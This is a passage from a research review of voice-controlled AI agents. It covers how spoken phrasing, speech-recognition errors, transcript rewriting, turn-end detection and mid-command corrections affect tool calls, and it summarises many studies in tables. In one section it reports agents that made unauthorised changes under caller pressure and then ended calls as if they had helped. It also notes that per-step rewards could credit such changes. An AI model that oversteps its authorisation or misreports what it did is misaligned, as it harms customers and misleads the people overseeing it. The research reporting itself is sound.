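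Five open models answered questions from six tests: three of arithmetic, one of coding and two of multiple choice. For each test, the researchers divided accuracy on the altered questions by accuracy on the originals. They then combined the six ratios, r₁ to r₆, into a geometric mean:

relative change = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₆)^(1/6) − 1

A result of −7.4% means that the models kept 92.6% of their original accuracy, not that they got 7.4 more questions wrong in every hundred.

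| Change to the question | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Conversational speech | −7.4% |
| Prepared talk | −4.1% |
| Conversational speech, fillers deleted | −7.6% |
| Conversational speech, wording tidied, order kept | −7.0% and −8.1% (two different rewriters) |
| Conversational speech, compressed | −24.1% |
| Original question, fillers added | −4.4% |
| Typing errors, average of six kinds | −3.0% |

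Surprisingly, deleting the fillers from the conversational version did not improve performance. Adding "um" and "you know" to a clean question did lower performance, so fillers can do harm by themselves, but the conversational version had other problems that remained without them.

To identify these problems, the researchers examined 20 arithmetic questions that one model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered correctly in written form but wrongly in conversational form. The model made no arithmetic errors, but in 11 cases it attached a fact to the wrong thing or dropped it, and in five it lost track of the final question. In one problem, a DVD lasts for 1,000 plays, and two DVDs have already been played 356 and 135 times. Given the written version, the model calculated (1000 − 356) + (1000 − 135) = 1509 remaining plays. Given the spoken version, which stated the limit in the middle of a long chain of clauses,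 it applied the limit to both DVDs combined and calculated 1000 − (356 + 135) = 509.

Commands to agents can fail in the same way. In "move the budget review and the call with Dina to Thursday and keep it to half an hour", the time limit might apply to the call or to both meetings. Punctuation alone would not help much. When the researchers removed capitals and punctuation from the original questions, accuracy fell by only 2.7%, which suggests that separate, complete sentences matter more than punctuation.

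Hu and colleagues also looked for a single measure that would predict how much changing a question would hurt accuracy. They measured the share of the question's original tokens, the words or pieces of words a language model reads, that remained after each change. Across 18 kinds of change, this share correlated strongly with the effect on accuracy (r = 0.79), while the amount of new material added was a poor predictor (r = −0.28). Compression was the most harmful change and kept only 52% of the original tokens. Swapping in words that sound alike kept 99% and had almost no effect on accuracy.

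This is a useful rule of thumb, but a correlation over 18 changes can't show that losing tokens causes the errors. Added fillers are an exception, since they left nearly 95% of the tokens in place and still lowered accuracy. A count of tokens, like the word error rate, also gives a lost "no" the same weight as a lost "um". The evidence that similar-sounding words do no harm is limited too, because the program swapped at most three words per question and never changed the numbers.

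In arithmetic and coding, where the model had to construct an answer, spoken phrasing lowered scores by six or seven percentage points more than typing errors did, but in multiple choice there was no difference. Composing a tool call is more like constructing an answer than choosing one, so agents may face the larger effect. When one model, Qwen3-8B, reasoned before answering 164 arithmetic questions, the loss from randomly replaced letters disappeared, while the loss from conversational speech fell only from 6.4 points to 5.5.

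These figures aren't reliable estimates for today's assistants. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and every test was a single question in English. Despite the paper's title, the researchers tested no agents, so no model could look anything up or ask what the speaker meant. The speech was text written by a model, with no transcription errors. Because the simulated speakers were told to keep every fact, HIVE also can't measure the omissions found in the chart study. It does show that spoken phrasing can mislead a model even when no facts are missing and every word is transcribed correctly.

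### When dictation software rewrites the words

Before the user sends a transcript, many dictation tools now use a language model to try to make it read as if it had been typed. In HIVE, this kind of rewriting caused the greatest harm. Compressing the simulated speech reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, from 71.8% to 45.5%.

Part of the loss came from changes in meaning. A model used as a judge rated only 73% of the compressed questions as having the same meaning as the originals. When the researchers kept only those questions, the relative loss fell from 24.1% to 14.9%. Even 14.9% may overstate the loss from compression that preserves meaning, because the judge was the same small model that had rewritten the questions. It missed a change of meaning in three of the 20 errors that the researchers read by hand.

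The compression was also severe, since the rewriter had instructions to make each question as short and direct as possible and was allowed to change the order. A commercial tool with a better model and milder instructions would probably do less damage. But gentler rewrites, which kept the order and only tidied the wording, didn't recover the accuracy lost to conversational speech either. For these models, cleaning up the transcript ranged from useless to very harmful.

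*Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem, found using mostly synthetic speech recordings. Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed each recording and then corrected its own transcript, with or without hearing the audio again. Without the audio, it introduced at least one error into 13% to 32% of the transcripts that had been perfect, depending on the collection. With the audio, it did so in 1% to 3%. In the transcript of one medical recording, it changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing".

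Average error rates can hide this. On medical dictation, the corrections made without audio broke slightly more words than they repaired, but the overall word error rate did not get worse because they also removed surplus words, such as the extra one counted when "postoperative" is split in two. Other edits don't change the rate at all. When another recogniser transcribed "oxiconazole", an antifungal drug, as the meaningless "oxyconosol", Gemini changed it to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. Each counts as one wrong word, but a reader would be more likely to notice the meaningless one.

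The instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the audio may not explain the whole improvement. The difference in instructions probably doesn't explain the damage, since the model without audio was told more strictly to leave uncertain passages alone. Voxtral, an open model that rarely made corrections, did not show the same pattern, so the risk depends on how readily the software edits.

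Hu and colleagues advise developers to remove disfluencies sparingly and not to restructure what the user said. Developers could also give the agent the original transcript alongside any cleaned version. If the software turns "Wednesday, no, Thursday, I think" into "Thursday", the agent could still see that the speaker had hesitated.

### Separating the speaker, the review and the software

The length, repetition and run-on sentences come from the speaker. The shortage of exact details probably does too, because speakers in the chart study left them out before any software was involved. Showing people a transcript may not fix this, since a missing colour or file path doesn't look like a mistake.

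Slips and mishearings reach the agent because speakers don't review their instructions before sending them, but it is uncertain how much difference reviewing would make. The programming study is the most direct evidence, but its groups of students who edited were too small to distinguish the benefit of editing from chance. Reading a transcript at the end also replaces only some of what typists do, because typists revise while they are still working out what to ask for.

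The software causes the damage from rewriting, even when the user's phrasing prompted the rewrite. This damage is also the easiest to remove, because a developer can turn rewriting off without asking users to speak differently.

A fourth difference is that models can follow spoken instructions less well than typed ones even when the words are identical. *Do What I Say* (2026) compared written prompts with human recordings of the same prompts on two speech models, Phi-4 Multimodal and Qwen2.5-Omni. Written prompts did better on transcription and translation into text, whatever the prompt's style, but the two did about equally well on tasks with spoken output. Informal and short prompts did worst overall. Neither word choice nor a dictation tool can explain the gap between written and spoken prompts, so some of it must come from how the models process audio.

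## How speech recognition errors reach the agent's actions

A misheard word matters only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose a user asks to move a meeting with Dina, and the name is transcribed as "Dana". The agent can use the calendar to catch the error if the user has no meeting with a Dana, but if the user has meetings with both, the agent may move the wrong one.

### From a misheard value to a lost task

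*SpeechGym* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) describes how one wrong character can make an agent fail a whole task. A customer reads out an order number. The agent picks the right tool and the right argument to fill in, but enters one character of the number incorrectly. The database has no such order and returns an error. The agent then repeats the same call, getting the same error each time, until it reaches the limit of 50 steps. The task scores zero, as it would if the agent had understood nothing.

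To measure how much of this comes from speech, the researchers took airline, shop and telecoms tasks from τ²-bench, a text-based test of customer service agents, and added banking tasks. Two copies of Qwen3-Omni, an open speech model, played the customer and the agent, and attempted the same tasks in speech and in writing with the same tools, databases and scoring. Tool calls were text in both conditions, so their arguments could not be garbled on the way to the database.

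| Share of runs with this failure | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard slot value | 32% | 2% |
| Tool error | 42% | 26% |
| Repeating the same failing call | 29% | 18% |

These figures fit the chain but don't show how often each step led to the next. Mishearing rose by 30 percentage points and tool errors by 16, so many misheard values probably caused no additional tool error. Some may have matched a real record, which is worse for the customer than an error message. Tool errors also occurred in a quarter of the text runs, where mishearing was almost absent.

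Fan and colleagues also found that, in the speech runs, the agent sometimes made an unauthorized change when the simulated caller was insistent, then ended the call as if it had helped. They suggest that pressure is more vivid in a voice than in a transcript, but they did not count this failure in the text runs for comparison.

### Training on failed calls

The researchers then trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a higher reward. Their method runs each task four times and compares each run with the others:

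advantage = (reward for this run − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)

If the only reward is for completing the task, a group of four failed runs scores 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the agent learns nothing from it. With this reward, 84% of groups gave no training signal. Adding 0.1 for every tool call that ran successfully and subtracting 0.1 for every one that failed reduced that share to 0.4%. Four failed runs might then score 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which favours the run with the most working calls.

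Each step also gets credit for what happens after it, with later rewards counting slightly less:

Gₜ = rₜ + 0.99 rₜ₊₁ + 0.99² rₜ₊₂ + …

The reward for the last step includes the result of the whole task, 1 for success and 0 for failure. This final check is needed because the reward for each step depends only on whether the call ran. A call that used a misheard order number belonging to another customer would still receive 0.1, and so would an unauthorised change that the database accepted.

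Fan and colleagues tested the trained agent on *τ-Voice* (2026), a separate benchmark with different simulated callers, telephone-quality audio and its own scoring code. The agent's pass@1, the share of tasks completed correctly on a single attempt, rose from 24% to 53%. Unauthorised changes fell from 23% of tasks to 10%, and repeated failing calls fell from 14% to 5%. The agent recovered from a mishearing in 62% of tasks, up from 42%, partly by asking callers to spell names and looking customers up in a different way.

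An agent could collect the small rewards by making pointless lookups, but the trained agent took slightly fewer turns than before training (24 instead of 26). The main limit is that τ-Voice draws on the same set of tasks as the training, so the result shows that the skills carry over to new voices and callers, but not whether they carry over to new kinds of work. The researchers also don't report whether the agent misheard less often after training, so much of the gain may come from handling mistakes better.

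### Why word error rate predicts task success poorly

Suppose someone says "Um, please move the budget review to Thursday at ten", which is ten words long, and two recognisers produce these transcripts:

| Transcript | Word error rate | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Move a budget review to Thursday at ten" | 30% (two words dropped, one changed) | Right meeting, right time |
| "Um, please move the budget review to Tuesday at ten" | 10% (one word changed) | Wrong day |

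The transcript with three times the error rate is the one that works.

In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) directly measured how automatic speech recognition (ASR) errors affect an agent's tool calls. They made seven versions of the transcript of each of 210 requests, each with a single edit to a different kind of word. In "Set the temperature to 22", for instance, one edit changes "the" to "a" and another changes "22" to "32". A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then turned each version into a tool call.

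| What the edit changed | Net loss in correct calls (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A word with no role in the task | 1.4 |
| A function word, such as "the" | 2.9 |
| Some other slot value | 9.5 |
| A word that signals which action to take | 12.4 |
| A name | 17.1 |
| A number | 21.9 |
| A negation | 25.7 |

The ranking was the same with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. The losses for numbers are smaller than expected, since changing a number should nearly always change the argument, and Wang and colleagues don't explain this. The ranking is probably more reliable than the sizes of the losses.

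Errors can also affect more than slot values. Of the 216 cases in which an edit turned a correct call into an incorrect one, 48% had a wrong argument value. The agent used the wrong tool in 19% and made the wrong choice about whether to call a tool in 8%. These results cover only the wording of the call, not what happened after it ran.

In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, word error rate correctly ranked three recognisers by how many calls the model got right, though it does little to predict which individual commands will go wrong. On 594 requests in synthetic speech, the model got 82.3% of calls right from correct transcripts. With the three recognisers, whose word error rates were 6.3%, 7.2% and 8.1%, it got 74.9%, 73.2% and 71.9% right.

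### Talk2Agent

Most tests of speech and tool calls use requests of a sentence or two. In *Talk2Agent*, Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied longer computer tasks, using 60 command-line tasks from the WildClawBench test and 351 desktop tasks from OSWorld. GPT-5.4 rewrote the written instructions as scripts to be read aloud, with file paths and symbols put into words, and human reviewers checked that the scripts kept the original meaning. Ten people recorded each command-line task and five recorded each desktop task, producing almost 32 hours of speech.

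Running every recording of the command-line tasks would have cost too much, so the agent runs for those tasks used synthetic speech. The agent, GPT-5.6-Luna, attempted each task three times with each kind of input. These are its average scores:

| Input to the agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Original text | 40.75% |
| Spoken-form text | 36.39% |
| Synthetic speech, transcribed by Parakeet | 24.20% |
| Synthetic speech, transcribed by Gemini | 40.84% |

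Parakeet, a dedicated speech recogniser, scored 12 points lower than the script it was transcribing. Gemini, a general model that accepts audio, scored higher than the script, perhaps because it turned spoken symbols back into usable file paths. But the averages varied by up to 3.6 points (one standard deviation) between rounds, so Gemini's gain could be chance. The drop from original to spoken-form text could be chance too.

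The desktop runs used the human recordings. Gemini 3.5 Flash, as the agent, scored 61.8% with the original text and between 55.4% and 58.9% with the five ways of handling speech. The loss was smaller than on command-line tasks, probably because the instructions were shorter and the tasks were different. A typical desktop recording lasted 12 seconds, while a command-line recording lasted nearly two minutes, so there were far more chances to lose a detail in the command-line instructions.

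Chiba and colleagues also built a measure of how much of the speaker's intent survives transcription. They divided the 60 command-line tasks into 549 separate requirements, such as a particular file name or output format. A language model judged whether each requirement was still present in a transcript, and the researchers put the surviving ones through the task's own scoring rules:

retained value = (score with surviving requirements − score with none) / (score with all − score with none)

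If a task gives no credit for work saved in the wrong folder, losing the folder's name reduces the retained value to zero, even if every other requirement is preserved. Weighting all requirements equally would understate this loss.

Across 500 combinations of task and input, this measure had a correlation of 0.466 with the agent's actual score, compared with 0.220 for word error rate, reversed so that higher meant better. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures account for about 22% and 5% of the variation in scores. Even the better measure leaves most of the variation unexplained, as one would expect when an agent can receive a good transcript and still fail the task for other reasons. The spoken runs behind these correlations used synthetic audio. When the researchers averaged over all tasks for each input, the correlation for word error rate rose to 0.514, which fits Wang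 and colleagues' finding that word error rate is more useful for comparing recognisers.

The scripts also differ from most spoken commands. Chiba and colleagues acknowledge that people may leave out or paraphrase paths and code instead of reading them aloud. Talk2Agent measures how well a system preserves details the speaker gave, but ordinary speakers give fewer details.

### Do speech models avoid the problem?

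A speech model has no separate transcript that could carry errors forward, but in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) argues that this often makes little difference. If the words alone are enough for a task, a speech model and a cascade built on the same language model should give the same answers, including wrong ones.

One speech model, Ultravox, behaved much like a cascade, in which a recogniser transcribes speech and a language model reads the transcript. Billa compared it with a cascade of the Whisper recogniser and Llama-3.1-8B, the language model inside Ultravox. When both put a news story under the wrong topic, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Removing the information about text from Ultravox's internal activity reduced its accuracy to almost nothing, which suggests that it depends on something like an internal transcript. Qwen2-Audio, another speech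 model, agreed with its matching cascade less often.

Billa found that cascades did better in noise. With background voices as loud as the speaker (0 dB), a cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points, while speech models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on the two harder tasks. Jung and Choi (2026) found the opposite in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, as did Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*. Semantic parsing turns a request into a structured form, such as a tool call.

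| | Billa | Jung and Choi | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Classify topics and sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions | Answer Korean questions about a written passage | Turn English commands into structured output |
| Speech | Synthetic | Synthetic | Human |
| Speech models | Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4 Multimodal, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni, after training on the task in text |
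| Noise | Background voices | Assorted noises | Background voices |
| Better in noise | Cascade | Speech model | Usually the speech model |

All three used the same main recogniser, Whisper large-v3, and took their noise from the same collection, so neither explains the disagreement. The task probably explains part of it. At 0 dB, where Billa's cascade lost a few points at most, the larger cascade in Choi and colleagues' study fell from 89.7% to 44.8% on smart-home tool calls. A news story about football is still recognisable after losing several words, but one wrong word can change the meaning of a two-word command. In one of their examples, the recogniser turned "Heat down" into "Feet down", and the cascade tried to deactivate "feet".

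Recognition errors can similarly easily change the meaning of Korean questions, because many Korean words differ by a single written character. One such error turned a question about the Qing dynasty's calendar into one about the "first" dynasty's calendar.

The choice of speech model probably matters too. Both studies in which direct audio did better used Qwen2.5-Omni, and they share two authors. On the smart-home calls at 0 dB, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 55.3%, ten points above the cascade but far below its own 90.2% in quiet. Billa tested different models, and the cascade in the noise figures used a different language model from the speech models. No study varies the task and the speech model separately, so the effect of each remains uncertain.

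Jung and Choi's comparison also overstates how much hearing the audio helps. In quiet conditions, the speech model answered 76.1% of questions exactly right, compared with 72.3% for the cascade. But the cascade's language model scored only 72.9% when given the original written questions, so the speech model was better at answering the questions even without transcription errors. The growth in its lead, from 3.8 points in quiet conditions to 9.9 in the worst noise, is better evidence that hearing the audio helps.

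#### Results on tool calls

Tests of tool calling don't favour either design consistently. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Voice*, converted a text test of tool calls into synthetic speech and compared three ways of giving the same requests to a model:

| Model | Written request | Direct audio | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
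| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

Direct audio and transcripts differ by at most 1.5 points. *Spoken Function Calling* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni both ways and found an even smaller gap, with 49.0% of calls correct from audio and 48.8% from transcripts. Either route can still be much less accurate than text. In the same study, Qwen3-32B, a larger language model, got 64.0% of calls correct from written requests but 49.0% from transcripts, and the researchers identified misrecognised names and numbers as the main obstacle.

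Speech models seem to be better at identifying the general request than its exact details. When Choi and colleagues gave a speech model a noisy recording of a request for "rap music", it identified the request as one for music but put "rock" in the tool call. The recogniser in the cascade transcribed "rap" correctly. *Audio2Tool* (Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in commands for cars, homes and wearable devices. For sentences with several requests, Qwen3-Omni chose the right tools 75% of the time, compared with 63% for a cascade of Whisper and a large Gemma model. But the cascade got the whole call right 37% of the time, compared with 29% for Qwen3-Omni. The two systems used different language models, so the difference in design may not explain these results.

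Training can also change which design scores higher. Fan and colleagues' speech model scored below a cascade on τ-Voice before they trained it (24% against 31%) and well above the cascade afterwards. In *VoxMind* (2026), a cascade also beat open speech models on agent tasks until the researchers trained a speech model for those tasks.

The wording of a request may matter more to an agent's user than the choice of design. Laskar and colleagues had language models rewrite the test's requests to be vaguer, then gave them to Qwen3-Omni as text. Its score fell from 62.2 to 37.6, whereas replacing the original text with speech had lowered it by only 1.8 points.

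### Alternative transcripts and confidence scores

Instead of a single transcript, a recogniser can pass on several candidates, or a confidence score for each word.

Candidate transcripts help only if at least one contains the right word. *RECOVER* (Kumar and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this on recordings of company earnings calls, using the error rate on names of people, organisations and products. When a language model picked the best of five transcripts from one recogniser, the rate fell only from 15.9% to 15.8%. Transcripts from different recognisers were more useful. Merging transcripts and correcting names from a list gave an error rate of 9.6% with five transcripts from one recogniser, and 7.4% with one transcript from each of five recognisers.

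A language model that writes a new transcript from the candidate transcripts can add words that no recogniser produced. Choosing one of the candidates prevents this, though the choice can still introduce a wrong word. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), a study of West Frisian, writing was slightly more accurate on average for one model, which reached a word error rate of 13.8% by writing and 14.7% by choosing.

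Confidence scores can limit how much a language model rewrites a transcript. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) reports tests on speech from people with speech disorders. On one collection, correction by a language model without these scores raised the word error rate from 10.8% to 20.0%. When the model also received the recogniser's confidence in its words, the rate was 10.6%, only slightly better than leaving the transcript uncorrected.

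A confidence score also doesn't help when the recogniser gives a wrong transcription a high score. This may happen with "Dana" because it is an ordinary name.

### Contextual word lists

An assistant can give the recogniser a list of words to expect, such as the names in the user's contacts. If the list contains Dina but not Dana, the recogniser is more likely to transcribe a name with an unclear vowel as "Dina". *Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues* (2026) found that lists greatly reduced errors on the listed words without increasing errors on other words.

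The same preference can put a listed word where the speaker said something else. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) describes this as a problem known since the early work on such lists. If the contacts include Dina but not Dana, whom the speaker has just met, the recognizer may transcribe "Dana" as "Dina". If both names are listed, the list doesn't help the recognizer choose between them.

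Long lists make this worse for some systems. *How to Recognize New Words* (2026) found that speech models made more errors as the list gained irrelevant words. Checking each listed word against the audio with a model, and keeping only those it classified as present, left between one and four words per recording on average and prevented the sharp loss of accuracy. Even with filtering, some errors can increase. The filter in *A Neural Model for Contextual Biasing Score Learning and Filtering* (2025) kept less than 1% of very long lists, but errors on other words still rose slightly because the system sometimes favoured the wrong phrase.

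Recognizing listed words better may not help the agent finish its task. Chiba and colleagues built word lists from the files and screens available to the agent. On the command-line tasks, the lists raised the score from 24.2% to 25.3% with Parakeet and from 40.8% to 43.2% with Gemini, but both gains were within the variation between runs. On 15 tasks chosen because their folders held the most relevant material, the lists lowered the score with Parakeet from 40.6% to 34.0%.

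### Correction by a language model

A language model can repair a transcript by using what people are likely to say. This works when enough of the original survives for the model to identify the intended words from context. In one example from Kudryavtsev and colleagues, a model without access to the recording correctly changed "forxa 10 mg tablet" to "forxiga", the name of a real drug. The same reliance on likely wording produced the wrong drug names and altered diagnoses that make dictation software risky.

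Audio helps a model correct a transcript most when a different system produced the transcript. Kudryavtsev and colleagues gave Gemini a Whisper transcript that had "see you soon" in place of "seizure". Without the recording, Gemini left the phrase alone, as its instructions discouraged such a large change. With the recording, it restored "seizure". On medical dictation, adding the audio raised the share of words that Gemini repaired in Whisper's transcripts from 2.1% to 3.3%, though some of that increase may come from the different instructions. When Gemini corrected its own transcripts, adding the audio made it repair fewer words. It had already processed the recording once, so processing it again may have provided little new evidence.

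Another safeguard is to restrict what the model may write. Kumar and Sachdeva's system, RECOVER, lets a model replace a phrase only with a name from a supplied list. The replacement must also resemble the original spelling, and a second check by a language model can reject it. They compared this with giving the same model the same list and letting it edit freely:

| Method, using GPT-4o-mini | Error rate on names | Words changed |
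|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.9% | None |
| Free correction with the list | 10.6% | 5.85% |
| RECOVER | 11.4% | 0.21% |

Free correction restored slightly more names, but names made up less than 2% of the words in these recordings, so most of its edits changed other words. It also dropped far more words, and for an agent, losing a "not" could easily matter more than correcting a name.

Kumar and Sachdeva argue that an incomplete list is safe because a name missing from it is just left uncorrected. The average results support this up to a point. With only a quarter of the list, the error rate on names was 14.6%, which was better than with no correction. But a system that can write only listed names can replace an unlisted name with a similar listed one. With a stronger model and the full list, the share of transcribed names that were correct fell from 92.7% to 89.8%, although the system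 recovered more of the names people said.

Whether correcting transcripts helps an agent depends on the recogniser and the task. Chiba and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repair technical terms when the agent's files supported the change. On the 15 tasks with the most relevant files, this raised the agent's score with Parakeet transcripts from 40.6% to 52.5%. Across a broader set of 50 tasks, it made no difference. With Gemini's transcripts, which were already good, the score on all 60 tasks fell from 40.8% to 37.3%.

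Warning an agent that its transcript may contain mistakes gives it no evidence about which words are wrong, and may not help. Jung and Choi added such a warning to the Korean questions and asked four language models to infer what the speaker had meant. The two larger models' results barely changed, and one of the smaller models did worse.

If the speech recognizer passed both "Dina" and "Dana" to the agent as alternatives, the agent could check them against the calendar. If the speaker has meetings with both this week, the agent will have to ask which one they meant.

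## Knowing when a command is complete, corrected or meant for someone else

When someone types a command, pressing Enter shows that the command is finished, that the words on the screen are the version they want, and that they are addressing the agent. A voice agent has to judge all of this from the sound and the words. The person walking to the train might pause before naming a day, change Wednesday to Thursday, and then tell a friend to hurry up, all within a few seconds.

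### Detecting the end of a command

A common way to tell when a command is complete is to wait for silence. A program called a voice activity detector labels each short slice of audio as speech or not speech, and the agent treats the command as finished once the detector has found no speech for a set time. *Everything Counts* (2025), a study of how people talk with voice agents, reports that OpenAI's real-time voice interface uses this method.

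Waiting longer before responding makes an agent less likely to interrupt, but slower. Suppose a user says "Move my thing with Dina to", pauses for 0.8 seconds to remember the day, and carries on. An agent that responds after half a second of silence will cut in before it hears the day. Waiting a full second would avoid this, but would add a second to every exchange, even when the user has only said "yes".

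Newer detectors try to predict the end of a turn instead of timing the silence after it. Some are trained on recorded conversations to estimate who will be speaking in the next few moments. Others, which Xu and colleagues call semantic, check whether the words so far make a complete request, so they would keep waiting after "Move my thing with Dina to".

Words can mislead a detector too, because "Move my thing with Dina to Wednesday" is a complete request whether or not "no, Thursday" follows. This may explain why, in an experiment cited in the survey *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026), a detector declared the end too early more often when text was added to the acoustic cues. The survey also describes a system that predicts the end and starts preparing an answer in advance. This cut the average delay by 505 milliseconds but increased speculative computation,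 work the system may have to throw away, by 28.4%.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured delays and interruptions using real speech. Twelve people acted out 100 scenarios, such as booking a flight or changing a payment account, in their own words, with natural fillers, pauses and corrections. The six systems tested were five speech models and a cascade of Whisper, GPT-4o and a speech synthesiser.

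| System | Spoke before the user finished | Average time to a useful answer | Gave no timely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 13.5% | 6.9 s | 4% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 14.1% | 7.3 s | 8% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 19.2% | 4.3 s | 22% |
| Grok | 25.5% | 6.7 s | 6% |
| Cascade | 33.0% | 10.1 s | 0% |
| Ultravox | 47.9% | 8.4 s | 4% |

The cascade was the slowest system but still interrupted a third of the time, so a slow system doesn't necessarily give speakers more time to finish. Most of the cascade's delay came from running three programs in sequence. Pauses in the middle of a command caused trouble for every system, and none completed more than 56% of the tasks that contained them.

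Some systems fill the delay with a phrase such as "Let me check on that". Ultravox did so in 88% of its replies, often while the user was still talking. The phrase does less harm if the agent keeps listening while it speaks. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes a system that keeps listening, and on the same benchmark its tool calls usually still reflected the complete request.

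The agent also has to decide whether a sound during its reply is an interruption. *Everything Counts* points out that an agent relying on silence will stop for any audible speech, including an acknowledgement like "uh huh". Noise can also make it stop. *The Voice on the Line* (2026), which tested noise filters on simulated phone calls, found that another person's voice was the hardest sound to filter out, because it is also speech.

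### "Wednesday, no, Thursday"

Once the agent has heard the whole command, a language model can usually tell that Thursday replaces Wednesday. The difficulty comes when the agent interprets the command as it arrives. Xu and colleagues describe older dialogue systems that handled this by building an interpretation from linked units, which the system could add, revise or commit. For the Dina command, the steps might be:

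1. On hearing "Wednesday", the agent adds Wednesday as the day and looks up which hours are free.
2. On hearing "no", it marks the day as doubtful. It shouldn't delete the day yet, because the speaker might be about to say "no later than noon".
3. On hearing "Thursday", it replaces the day and discards everything it had worked out from Wednesday, including the free hours.
4. When it has enough evidence that the speaker has settled on Thursday, it commits and moves the meeting.

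The links between units matter in the third step, because an agent that changes the day but keeps a start time it chose from Wednesday's calendar may book over another meeting.

Full-Duplex-Bench v3 shows how often current designs get this wrong. The table gives the share of tasks each system completed for commands with fillers such as "um" and for commands with a self-correction. The last column gives the share of tool calls made before the user finished speaking.

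| System | Tasks with fillers | Tasks with self-corrections | Early tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 62% | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 62% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 59% | 35% | 17% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 35% | 23% |
| Grok | 48% | 29% | 42% |
| Cascade | 45% | 18% | Not reported |

The speech model that acted early least often was the best at handling corrections, and the one that acted early most often was the worst. Five systems are too few to show that acting early was the cause. The self-correction percentages also match a total of 17 recordings, not the 21 scenarios the paper counts, so one recording changes a score by about six points.

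In one case, a speaker changed the destination from Rome to Milan and the date from June 1 to June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 called its tool with Rome as the destination 2.27 seconds before the speaker finished. The cascade also used Rome, because its recogniser had finalised the first part of the transcript before the correction arrived. GPT-Realtime called its tool 2.55 seconds after the speaker finished and got both details right.

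Acting early can save time. On a command with three requests and no corrections, Gemini Live 3.1 finished in 3.9 seconds and GPT-Realtime in 9.2, and both got everything right. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer versions may handle the tradeoff better, but a tool call made before the speaker corrects the command can't include the correction.

### Stopping the voice and stopping the action

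An agent that starts before the speaker has finished needs a way to cancel what it started. It can cancel a calendar search by ignoring the result, but it can't cancel an email it has sent. It therefore makes sense for the agent to look things up early but hold back any action it can't undo. To cancel reliably, it also needs a record of which actions depended on a detail the speaker later corrects, such as "Wednesday".

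Suppose the agent says "Moving it to Wednesday and letting everyone know", and the user shouts "No, stop!" The agent stops talking, but it will still send the emails unless the developer has connected audio playback to the task, because the two are separate processes. The technical report on the voice agent Qwen-Audio-Agent, cited by Negi and colleagues, treats interrupting speech and cancelling a task as separate events for this reason. They have to be separate because a user who cuts in with "yes, fine" while the agent reads out a long list of names wants it to stop talking and carry on working.

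An agent's silence is equally poor evidence that it has done nothing. Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken reply in 22 of the 100 scenarios in Full-Duplex-Bench v3, but still called tools in 86% of those 22. Grok called tools early far more often than Ultravox and talked over users far less, so its users would have had less warning of what it was doing.

When a user interrupts, the agent's record may also include words the user never heard. For example, if the user cuts the agent off before it says "everyone on the team", the record may still show that it announced the full list. VoiceLight, another system in the survey, avoids this by treating only the audio that played as part of the conversation.

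Few tests of voice agents would catch an action that continued after an interruption. Negi and colleagues reviewed 91 works on evaluating voice agents, and 13 of them checked either the actions the agent had executed or the resulting state of the outside system.

### Corrections that accumulate

People also correct things they said several turns ago. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with unscripted conversations of three to eight turns. A speaker might say "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six", then change another part of the order later. In the final turn, the speaker typically asked for a summary or revised version that included every change, and the model passed only if its answer met every item on that conversation's checklist.

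Models passed 18% of these correction tasks on average, the lowest rate among the benchmark's four categories. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed 49.6%. Reasoning before answering seems to help, since Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 26.5% without it and 43.6% with it. However, reasoning takes time, and a voice agent has to respond quickly.

The scores are low partly because the researchers built the benchmark from conversations in which contributors kept talking to GPT-4o Audio or Gemini 2.5 Pro until it failed. All the models are also at least a year old. The tasks are more like a long planning conversation with an agent than a single command. In such a conversation, a model can handle each correction when the user makes it and still lose track of one by the end.

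### The Echo that sent a private conversation

In 2018, an Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs the Alexa assistant, recorded a couple talking at home in Portland, Oregon, and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees in Seattle. CBS News reported that the couple had been discussing hardwood floors. *Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her Conversation* (Pullen, 2018) reports that the employee called to tell them to unplug their Alexa devices.

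DW's *Amazon's Alexa shares private conversation* gives the company's account of what happened:

1. The Echo interpreted a word in the conversation as "Alexa", which woke it up.
2. It interpreted something said later as "send message".
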